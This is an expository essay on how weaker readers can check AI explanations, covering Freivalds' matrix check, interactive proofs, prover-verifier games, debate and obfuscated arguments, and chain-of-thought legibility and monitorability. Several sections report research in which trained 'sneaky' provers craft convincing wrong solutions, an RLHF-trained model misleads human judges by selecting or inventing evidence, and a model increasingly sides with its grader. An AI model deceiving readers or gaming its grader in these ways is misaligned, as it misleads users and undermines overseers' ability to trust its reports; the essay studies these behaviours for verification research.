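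They lack something that a checked proof doesn't have to supply, such as a method for the next problem. A paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight, went some way towards providing both. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on the same day as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. They say the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra. They first verified the argument carefully, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

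## Derivations that a weaker reader can check

Khanna, Putterman and Song could verify GPT-6.2 Astra's argument because they knew a lot about such problems. Most people who read an AI's explanation are weaker in the subject than the model. They usually have no formal proof to check in Lean and only a few minutes to decide whether to believe the answer.

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier couldn't find the proof alone and doesn't trust the prover, but can ask questions and check the replies.

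The check is sound if the verifier rejects false claims, however cleverly the prover argues for them. It is complete if the verifier accepts true claims that the prover argues for properly. Most interactive proofs allow a small chance of error. A useful check needs both properties, since a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

Ximenes asked for something like both completeness and soundness. He wanted solvers never to be afraid to write in the right answer, which is a kind of completeness, and his complaint that "Close (6)" fits too many words is about soundness. But he could assume that the setter wanted the solver to succeed eventually, while an interactive proof has to work even when the prover is lying.

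### Checking a matrix product by tossing coins

Rusins Freivalds published a good example in 1977. Suppose a model multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To get each entry of the product, we match a row of A with a column of B, multiply the paired numbers and add the results. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

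The model's answer, C, is (19, 22) and (43, 51), and the last entry is wrong. To test C without redoing the multiplication, the verifier tosses a coin twice to choose a list x of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The verifier multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times x. If C is right, the two must be equal.

With x = (1, 1), B times x is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times x is (41, 94), so C is wrong. The coins can fall in four ways:

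| x | A times (B times x) | C times x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product can pass more often. Suppose C has a mistake in its second column, and take two lists that differ only in their second number, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1). Changing that number from 0 to 1 adds the true second column to one side of the comparison and the false one to the other. Since these columns differ, the two sides can't be equal both before and after the change, so at least one list in each pair exposes the mistake.

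The verifier has to choose x at random, after the model has given its final C. If the verifier always used (1, 1), the model could give the bottom row as (44, 49), and its two mistakes would cancel.

A wrong product passes each check with probability at most 1/2, so it passes five with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. For matrices this small, redoing the multiplication would be quicker. But for matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while one of Freivalds' checks takes at most three million.

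The calculation so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any slip leads them to reject a correct product, that product passes five checks with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In the worst case for a wrong product, every slip lets it pass the check, which raises its chance of passing each check from 50% to 51%. Its chance of passing all five is then about 3.5%. Ten checks would cut this to about 0.1%, but only 82% of correct products would pass.

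### A person as the verifier

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this method for a person questioning a language model. Its stated aim is "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the person decides whether to accept a claim by checking what supports it or follows from it, without looking inside the model.

The claim stays fixed. The model gives its argument, the person picks something to check, and the model supplies the details. Each time a check passes, the person adds to a running score. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. Questions that only ask for clarification use up time but don't change the score.

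The score starts at 1. If a false claim has at most a 51% chance of passing a check, each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.51, or about 1.96. A person who will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim sets the threshold at 1/0.05, which is 20. Four passes raise the score to about 15 and a fifth raises it to about 29, so the person accepts the claim after five passes.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees:

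- **Soundness:** If the claim is false, the chance that the person ever accepts it is at most the chosen 5%, whatever the model says. The proof works like a result about gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.
- **Completeness:** If the claim is true, multiply together the chances, for each round, that the model replies adequately and that the person checks the reply correctly. The person accepts the claim with at least this probability, provided there is time to reach the threshold.

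The soundness guarantee holds even if the model is dishonest, but it depends on two probabilities that someone has to justify for each task: the chance that a check exposes a false claim, and the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. The second has to hold even if the model gives accurate details in a layout that makes mistakes likely.

Freivalds' check is unusually good because a single wrong entry shows up in at least half of the tests. For most claims, a random test is less likely to expose a single error. In one of the paper's examples, a model produces the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that the schedule meets 100 separate requirements. If it breaks one, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking that requirement. An organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 random draws to reduce the risk of missing the problem to 5%.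 Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Several small checks can still be better than one big one. For a product of two 20 × 20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who does the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which could leave a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. Five of Freivalds' checks reduce that chance to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the difficulty figures for both tasks, and when they halve the figure for the whole multiplication, that method also meets both of their targets.

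Nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues' own simulations had no human participants. One language model, the prover, answered multiple-choice questions and broke its argument into claims. Another, the verifier, accepted the argument, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

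| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
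| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku was a useful verifier on GPQA Diamond, but on the harder questions it was at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. It may have lacked the knowledge to tell which parts to challenge.

The researchers also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those came on questions that were hard for Haiku too.

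These results don't test the two guarantees. The verifier model kept no score and chose what to ask, so nobody could say how likely each question was to expose a wrong answer.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Few explanations come with anything like Freivalds' check. Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can judge, and hope that people can judge them too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can easily check it, and state that legibility has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

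They used a large model from the GPT-4 family as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The game went like this:

1. The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, and an answer key showed which had the right final answer.
2. The researchers trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
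3. They then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
4. They added both provers' new solutions to the verifier's training material and started another round with a fresh copy of each model.

The sneaky prover had to find convincing derivations of wrong answers, so the game amounts to running the rival-answer test thousands of times. A trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next because the verifier had seen it.

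The tricks became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it was writing that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. A reader who checked this arithmetic with a calculator would find no mistake, and would have to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

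To test whether people could check the solutions, the researchers recruited 75 raters and gave them 45 seconds per solution. They collected 15,983 judgements, after excluding four raters who did no better than chance. They compared the helpful prover with the model they had started from and with a model trained only to get the right answer.

OpenAI's 2024 research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, reports that training a model only for right answers made its solutions hard to read. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Raters made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as they did judging the starting model's. By the end of the prover-verifier game, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's.

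The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check but less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on right answers, and improved only half as much over the starting model. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

They also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge as training went on. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers acknowledge that the raters may have learned or become tired during that time, and tiredness alone could explain the decline.

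The verifier also had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. When the researchers shrank it by another factor of ten, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When they made it as large as the prover, it stopped getting better at resisting the sneaky prover, and the solutions were again hard to read. They suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

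### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought that the legibility tax might be higher than it needed to be, because they had used the same text both to help the model find the answer and to help a reader check it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, and another could rewrite its working in a readable form. They also worried that training a chain of thought to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions.

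Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver only to get right answers on school maths problems, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions, using a game like Kirchner and colleagues'. The "faithful" translator had to write a convincing solution that ended in the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator had to write one that ended in a wrong answer. A smaller model acted as the verifier.

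They tested the system on 1,024 new problems. The solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions got 56.9% right, so translation barely reduced accuracy. Their version of the original game, with a single prover, reached only 22.3%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The single prover had to write its polished solution without first working out the problem, and Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of its low score. Their models were also small and old, and the untrained model solved only 9.6% of the problems.

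The translator starts with the answer, as Ximenes did with BEDLAM, and that doesn't count against the derivations it writes. But the word "faithful" could mislead, because in Kim and Lee's paper it means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The answers matched 99.8% of the time, which isn't hard to achieve when the translator's instructions include the solver's answer.

The translator's instructions also include keeping the solver's reasoning, but the training doesn't reward this. A translation that kept the reasoning would still describe only the solver's written steps, which may not be how the solver reached its answer. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and the system depends on the verifier to reject it.

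Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, but they print some examples. One problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator wrote that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. Kim and Lee say it had become sneakier by not adding the numbers together, but the faithful translator had left out the same sum. The two derivations differ only in the last line, so the faithful one fails the rival-answer test. Most readers could supply the missing addition. But the training was supposed to make such gaps less common, and checking against the answer key doesn't reveal this one, because the faithful translator's answer, 168, is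 right.

### One false step among a thousand

School maths solutions are short enough to read in full. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. A reader who checks five steps at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the reader would need to check 950.

A prover who knew which step was false might give it away under questioning. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case, in which nobody knows which step is false. Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. In principle, the judge can settle a huge argument by checking only that claim.

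Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions about icebergs, train tracks and balls on strings. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

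For example, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 isn't prime. This calculation shows that 91 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13.

Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor them. A dishonest debater can therefore falsely claim that such a number is prime, arguing that it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but knows no fast way to tell which. Anyone who could always tell would soon find a factor as the dishonest debater kept halving the range.

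Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why testing for primes is so much easier than factoring. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that one of the steps must be wrong, so the judge sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or not.

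Barnes and Christiano considered and rejected the idea of recognising an obfuscated argument by checking whether it is the real reason for the debater's belief. An honest expert may reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then have to write a much longer argument for a judge who doesn't share them. That argument may not be the real reason for the expert's belief either, so the check wouldn't distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

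Every step in an obfuscated argument may be checkable, and someone who checked them all would find the mistake. Lean checks every step, so these arguments pose no problem for it, but a person with only a few minutes can't do the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such a reader can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

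### Making the prover find the mistake

One reply is to stop checking only a small part of the argument. In a version of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024, the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without extraordinary computing power, but somebody has to produce every step.

The most developed reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, still breaks her argument into claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and her gain is proportional to his error.

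Suppose Alice presents ten claims and both debaters know that one is false, but not which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she breaks that claim into ten more, one of which may be false, he gives each a 99% chance, and his error is about 1 point. After another round, it is about 0.1 points. Alice gains almost nothing, because she has no better idea than Bob where the mistake is.

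Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, counter a dishonest Alice in this way without much more computing power than she has. This gives soundness even against obfuscated arguments. But Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of claims he has to judge at once. Their upper limit on it includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

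Completeness needs an extra condition, because a dishonest Bob could also give low estimates to Alice's true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable, which means small doubts about the separate claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

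The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. If 400 of 600 studies are favourable, 100 of those would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, 4 will be wrong on average, so the chance that 100 or more are wrong is at most 4%, even if their errors are related. Here ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, exactly one step is always wrong if the errors never coincide. The proof then always fails, and ρ is 100.

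The method suits a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence much better than one that rests on a long chain of steps. Alice's guaranteed reward for an honest argument shrinks as ρ grows, and the theory ensures less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims. Bob can win even when the conclusion is true if Alice can't find a stable way to present it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish an honest but unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

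Their own paper shows how hard it can be to find a flaw in a long argument. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are listed as co-authors of the corrected version from July 2026.

Another reply, *How to avoid debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), does without the second debater. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the paper treats a task as a long computation that occasionally requires a person's judgement. An efficient program checks the computation and needs only a few of those judgements to catch a false claim. But the method defines the person's judgements as correct, whereas the problem for Zhang and colleagues is that the person may make mistakes.

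All of these methods need an argument whose smallest steps a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check. An expert may have learned which ideas to trust from hundreds of similar cases. A language model learns from far more examples than any person, so many of its correct answers may rest on patterns learned in the same way.

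## Where the comparison fails for learned systems

A language model's explanation may lack any of the advantages that Ximenes's rules rely on. Crossword setters can usually put what they know into words. Ximenes chose BEDLAM and what to say about it, and he could justify every word of the clue to anyone who complained. He could also take other facts about crosswords for granted. A clue has one author, who means one thing by it. Its conventions are public and change slowly. It leads to a single answer by two routes, and it is short enough that a missing piece is easy to notice. The setter wants the solver to succeed in the end, and an editor sees the clue before the public does. Most of the solver's work is deduction or close to it.

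### One author with one intended reading

Afrit told setters to say what they mean, which assumes they have a meaning in mind. When solvers objected to the clue for PETULANCE, its setters could explain that they had been thinking of a singer. A model may have no intended meaning behind a line of its reasoning.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that we shouldn't read a chain of thought as an explanation. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while working on a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person has time to read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write whatever they will need after the next reset, such as partial results, abbreviations, or marks that look like gibberish to anyone else, so an outsider could easily misread the board.

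A model also adds one token at a time, and only the text carries information from each step to the next. Models store some numbers to avoid repeating calculations, but these numbers could be recomputed from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text a state, meaning the information a computation needs to continue.

Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), which turn up in many counting problems. To get the next number, the program pairs the list so far with the same list in reverse, multiplies each pair and adds the results. So 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The program needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list doesn't show how the program used them. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report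 42, but anyone who read 24 as the fifth Catalan number would be wrong.

The best reply is that a reader can check a text without knowing what its author intended. Someone who found 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 on a scrap of paper and knew the rule could confirm every number without asking who wrote it. The second list would rightly fail the same check. Applied to a model, Afrit's maxim would require that its words, in their ordinary meaning, support its answer. Levy and colleagues also point out that training shapes the final answer for people to read, so an explanation there is easier to defend as communication than the chain of thought is. They leave open whether a single text can both carry the state and give a reader an effective way to verify the answer.

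If a clue has two readings, its setter can say which one was right. Readers of a model's reasoning lose that recourse, because the model can only write more text, which may not match whatever produced the original step. They should probably treat an ambiguous step as missing.

People are also poor at telling which of a model's earlier sentences affect its later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates chains of thought for school maths problems. For each question, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a marked sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

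In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The problem also gave the distance, so the model could still get it from there without the earlier sentence. The test measures what influences the model's wording, whereas someone checking the arithmetic wants to know what supports it. The low scores should therefore worry people who read a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer more than people who read it as an argument for that answer.

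### Conventions that stay public

A crossword setter can't give "flower" the private meaning "bicycle", but a model's chain of thought may have no such restriction. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results and adjust its parameters to make those results more likely. If they reward only the final answer, the words before it can be anything that helps the model reach that answer.

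Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a version of this. They measure a model's drift from human language as the average of ln(p/q) over what people write, where p and q are the probabilities that a person and the model, respectively, would write a given piece of reasoning and answer. This drift has a fixed upper limit when the model learns by imitating worked examples, but no limit when it learns only from rewards for right answers. They agree that training on rewards needn't cause any drift, even though it permits it.

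Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning from more capable models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the model's answers as well as its reasoning. Suppose people get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time and a model gets it right 99% of the time. The drift is at least 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43. For a model that is right 99.9999% of the time, it is at least 2.26, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even if the model writes only plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that changes in the answers alone can produce the result. They still count this as drift, because a model that followed people's faulty arguments with right answers would be using the words differently. But a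 model could also reach the right answers by writing better arguments, without using the words differently.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school maths, by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with five runs of each. Other models read part of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, these readers did worse with reasoning from the versions trained by reinforcement learning than from those trained by imitation, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also followed each other's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reasoning in each run had drifted in its own direction. But imitating worked solutions may have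 made the reasoning of the imitation-trained versions unusually clear, so drift may not explain the whole gap.

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reprint a piece of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the complete line "Ear illusions." In *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("People find it harder and harder to understand AI"), the Chinese technology writer Techno 之王 (2026) describes chains of thought that Bronson Schoen read at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" became far more common during training, and Schoen estimated that they had close to their English meanings about a third of the time.

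"Craft" often seemed to mean preparing text for the user, which a reader could learn as jargon. But "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a maths problem with no apparent connection to the text around it. A private word with a steady meaning is no worse than an unfamiliar abbreviation, but a reader can't learn a convention if the word has that meaning only some of the time.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models on hard problems that the models had solved. One of the grades was for legibility, or whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and the models' averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. The grader gave much lower marks when the researchers put the reasoning into code,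 nonsense or an invented language, so it could at least recognise bad cases.

But the grader was a model, and the researchers could test only models whose raw reasoning they could see. The only OpenAI model among them was GPT-OSS-120B, while the oddest examples come from models whose raw reasoning OpenAI keeps private. Private vocabulary may be a serious problem in some models and barely exist in others. Levy and colleagues suggest that it might be rare because models learn from so much human writing that using words in their ordinary sense may come easiest.

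Legible reasoning may still not help a weaker reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the beginnings of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models could then reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. They conclude that the highest-performing models help least, but in their own ranking Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the third and fourth most accurate, came first and third for helpfulness.

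Developers can also reward readable reasoning directly. According to Sullivan and Koller, when DeepSeek did this to stop a model from mixing languages, the model performed worse. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which a similar reward restored consistent language without reducing accuracy.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. Training with this reward made three models easier to monitor after other training had made them harder to monitor. But reasoning in a private code could also be informative, so the reward doesn't guarantee plain English.

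Most users read only the final reply, where the problem is milder. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared nine recent models with human writers. All nine used more unusual word combinations and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that suit people or animals. The models also turned nouns into verbs, as in "calendar it". Psychologists associate such features with harder reading, though a reader can still work out what "calendar it" means. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons.

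### Two routes to one answer

The definition and the wordplay of a clue confirm each other because the setter controls neither the dictionary nor the alphabet. If a solver misunderstands "chaperone", the wrong answer is very unlikely to be an anagram of CORSET. Suppose a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing each of two checks. It has a 1% chance of passing both if the checks are independent, but still a 10% chance if any wrong answer that passes one also passes the other.

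Many of the questions people ask have no second route to the answer. If a shopkeeper asks a model whether to open another branch, the model might give three good arguments for doing so. But all three come from the same model and the same information, and it might have found three equally good arguments against. Adding more arguments doesn't give the shopkeeper an independent check. There may also be more than one good answer, since a branch in the next town and a better website could both be sensible.

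Developers have a similar difficulty in training. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) distinguishes questions where a program can check the model's answer against a known one from tasks such as long proofs, where it can't. Emmons and colleagues graded only the reasoning that had led to right answers, so even the high legibility scores depend on an answer key, which someone with a new question doesn't have.

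People can often create a second route, though it may cost money. The shopkeeper could look at the accounts of a similar branch or run a market stall for a month. Asking another model is cheaper, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, as when two of them gave the answer RABBETS.

### Omissions that leave no gap

A solver who has accounted for all but one word of a clue knows that something is missing. An ordinary explanation has no fixed number of parts, so its reader has no such check. When GPT-5.2 declined to swerve into four women, it stated a principle and applied it correctly. It would have swerved into four men, but a reader could not have learned this from the explanation.

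The same thing can happen with numbers. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates the Catalan numbers two at a time and writes down only the second of each pair, giving 1, 5, 42. Readers who know the sequence will notice that numbers are missing, but others may think the list is complete.

Emmons and colleagues also graded coverage, meaning whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the answer. The five models averaged between 95.3% and 99.4%. In some of the failures, GPT-OSS-120B gave a solution that its reasoning had never mentioned. High coverage helps a reader check an answer, but it doesn't show that the text lists everything that influenced the model, since a complete derivation would get full marks even if the model had also used a hint.

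Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it out. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company didn't intend this. This matters mainly to people who want to know how a model reached its answer.

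A reader can expose some omissions by giving the model a fixed list of facts to account for. A doctor could list every symptom and test result and ask the model to account for each one, including any that count against its diagnosis. If the model ignored a rash on the list, the doctor would notice, just as a solver notices an unused word in a clue. This works only for factors the doctor thought to list. To test for others, someone can change one detail of the question and see whether the answer changes, as the researchers did when they swapped the men and the women. That doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the tester has to guess which detail to change.

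### A setter who wants the solver to succeed

Ximenes wanted solvers to see how his clues worked. He also had reason to care what they thought, because thousands of people saw the same clue and a bad one could bring complaints. Usually only one person reads a model's answer.

Developers instead shape a model's explanations by what they reward. They commonly train one model to predict how people will rate an answer, then reward another for answers with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this method on a model that had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them.

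These judges accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. When the researchers used ratings from a general chatbot website instead, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. Judges reported that the model defended wrong answers by choosing evidence selectively or making it up. The model was small, but the researchers had never asked it to mislead anyone.

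Training models to persuade can have a similar drawback. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that where such training made models more persuasive, it tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made small models more persuasive, even to models they hadn't trained with, but the study didn't test them on people.

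Rewards for right answers may avoid some of this, but they don't give a model a setter's motives either. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one of OpenAI's models sided more with its grader, and less with its users or developers, as this kind of training went on. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3.

However, a reader who can check an argument in full doesn't need its author to mean well. Interactive proofs are designed for provers who may be lying, and a sign error invalidates a proof whatever its author intended. Goodwill matters more when the reader can check only part of the case, as with Wen's judges, who had three minutes and a long passage. Readers then depend on the author to choose evidence fairly and to write clearly. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions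 became hard to read.

### Evidence that has to be weighed

A doctor who weighs the evidence properly can still reach the wrong diagnosis. A good forecast can fail, and two people who agree on all the facts may disagree about what to do. In these cases, even a careful derivation can't give the near-certainty that Ximenes wanted for TEARING.

Reasoning from uncertain evidence can still be fair, as long as the model states how strong the evidence is and where that strength comes from. Suppose that 1% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. A test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of patients without the disease. A model might write, "The test detects 90% of cases and this patient tested positive, so the patient probably has the disease." The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, although both are true.

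Of 1,000 such patients, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 patients with positive results, or about 9%, have the disease. A reader can check this arithmetic as strictly as the letters of an anagram. The three starting figures come from observation, so the model should cite the studies that produced them.

Doing the same calculation in odds is useful when there is more evidence. The odds of disease start at 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, so the odds become 10 to 99. A positive result from a second, equally good test would raise them to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%, but only if the tests make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same harmless substance, the second may add nothing. A fair derivation would have to state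 whether it assumes the mistakes are independent.

A model could still choose figures to suit a particular answer, so its figures should come from sources the reader can check, as a crossword setter's meanings for words should. If a figure is a guess, the model should label it as one and show how much the conclusion depends on it.

The rival-answer test also has to change, and here Araucaria, who could accept some doubt, is a better guide than Ximenes. Another diagnosis usually has some support, so the reader has to compare the two cases. A fair derivation would therefore include the best case for each serious rival and the evidence against that rival.

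Forecasts raise a further difficulty, because one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose that 28 of 40 similar branches made a profit in their first year, and that a model starts from this 70% and gives a reason for each adjustment. Its forecast may have been reasonable even if the shopkeeper's new branch loses money. The shopkeeper would learn more from a hundred of the model's earlier 70% forecasts, of which about 70 should have come true. Anyone relying on a forecast should therefore want to know the forecaster's record, whereas Ximenes wanted clues that people could solve without knowing the setter.

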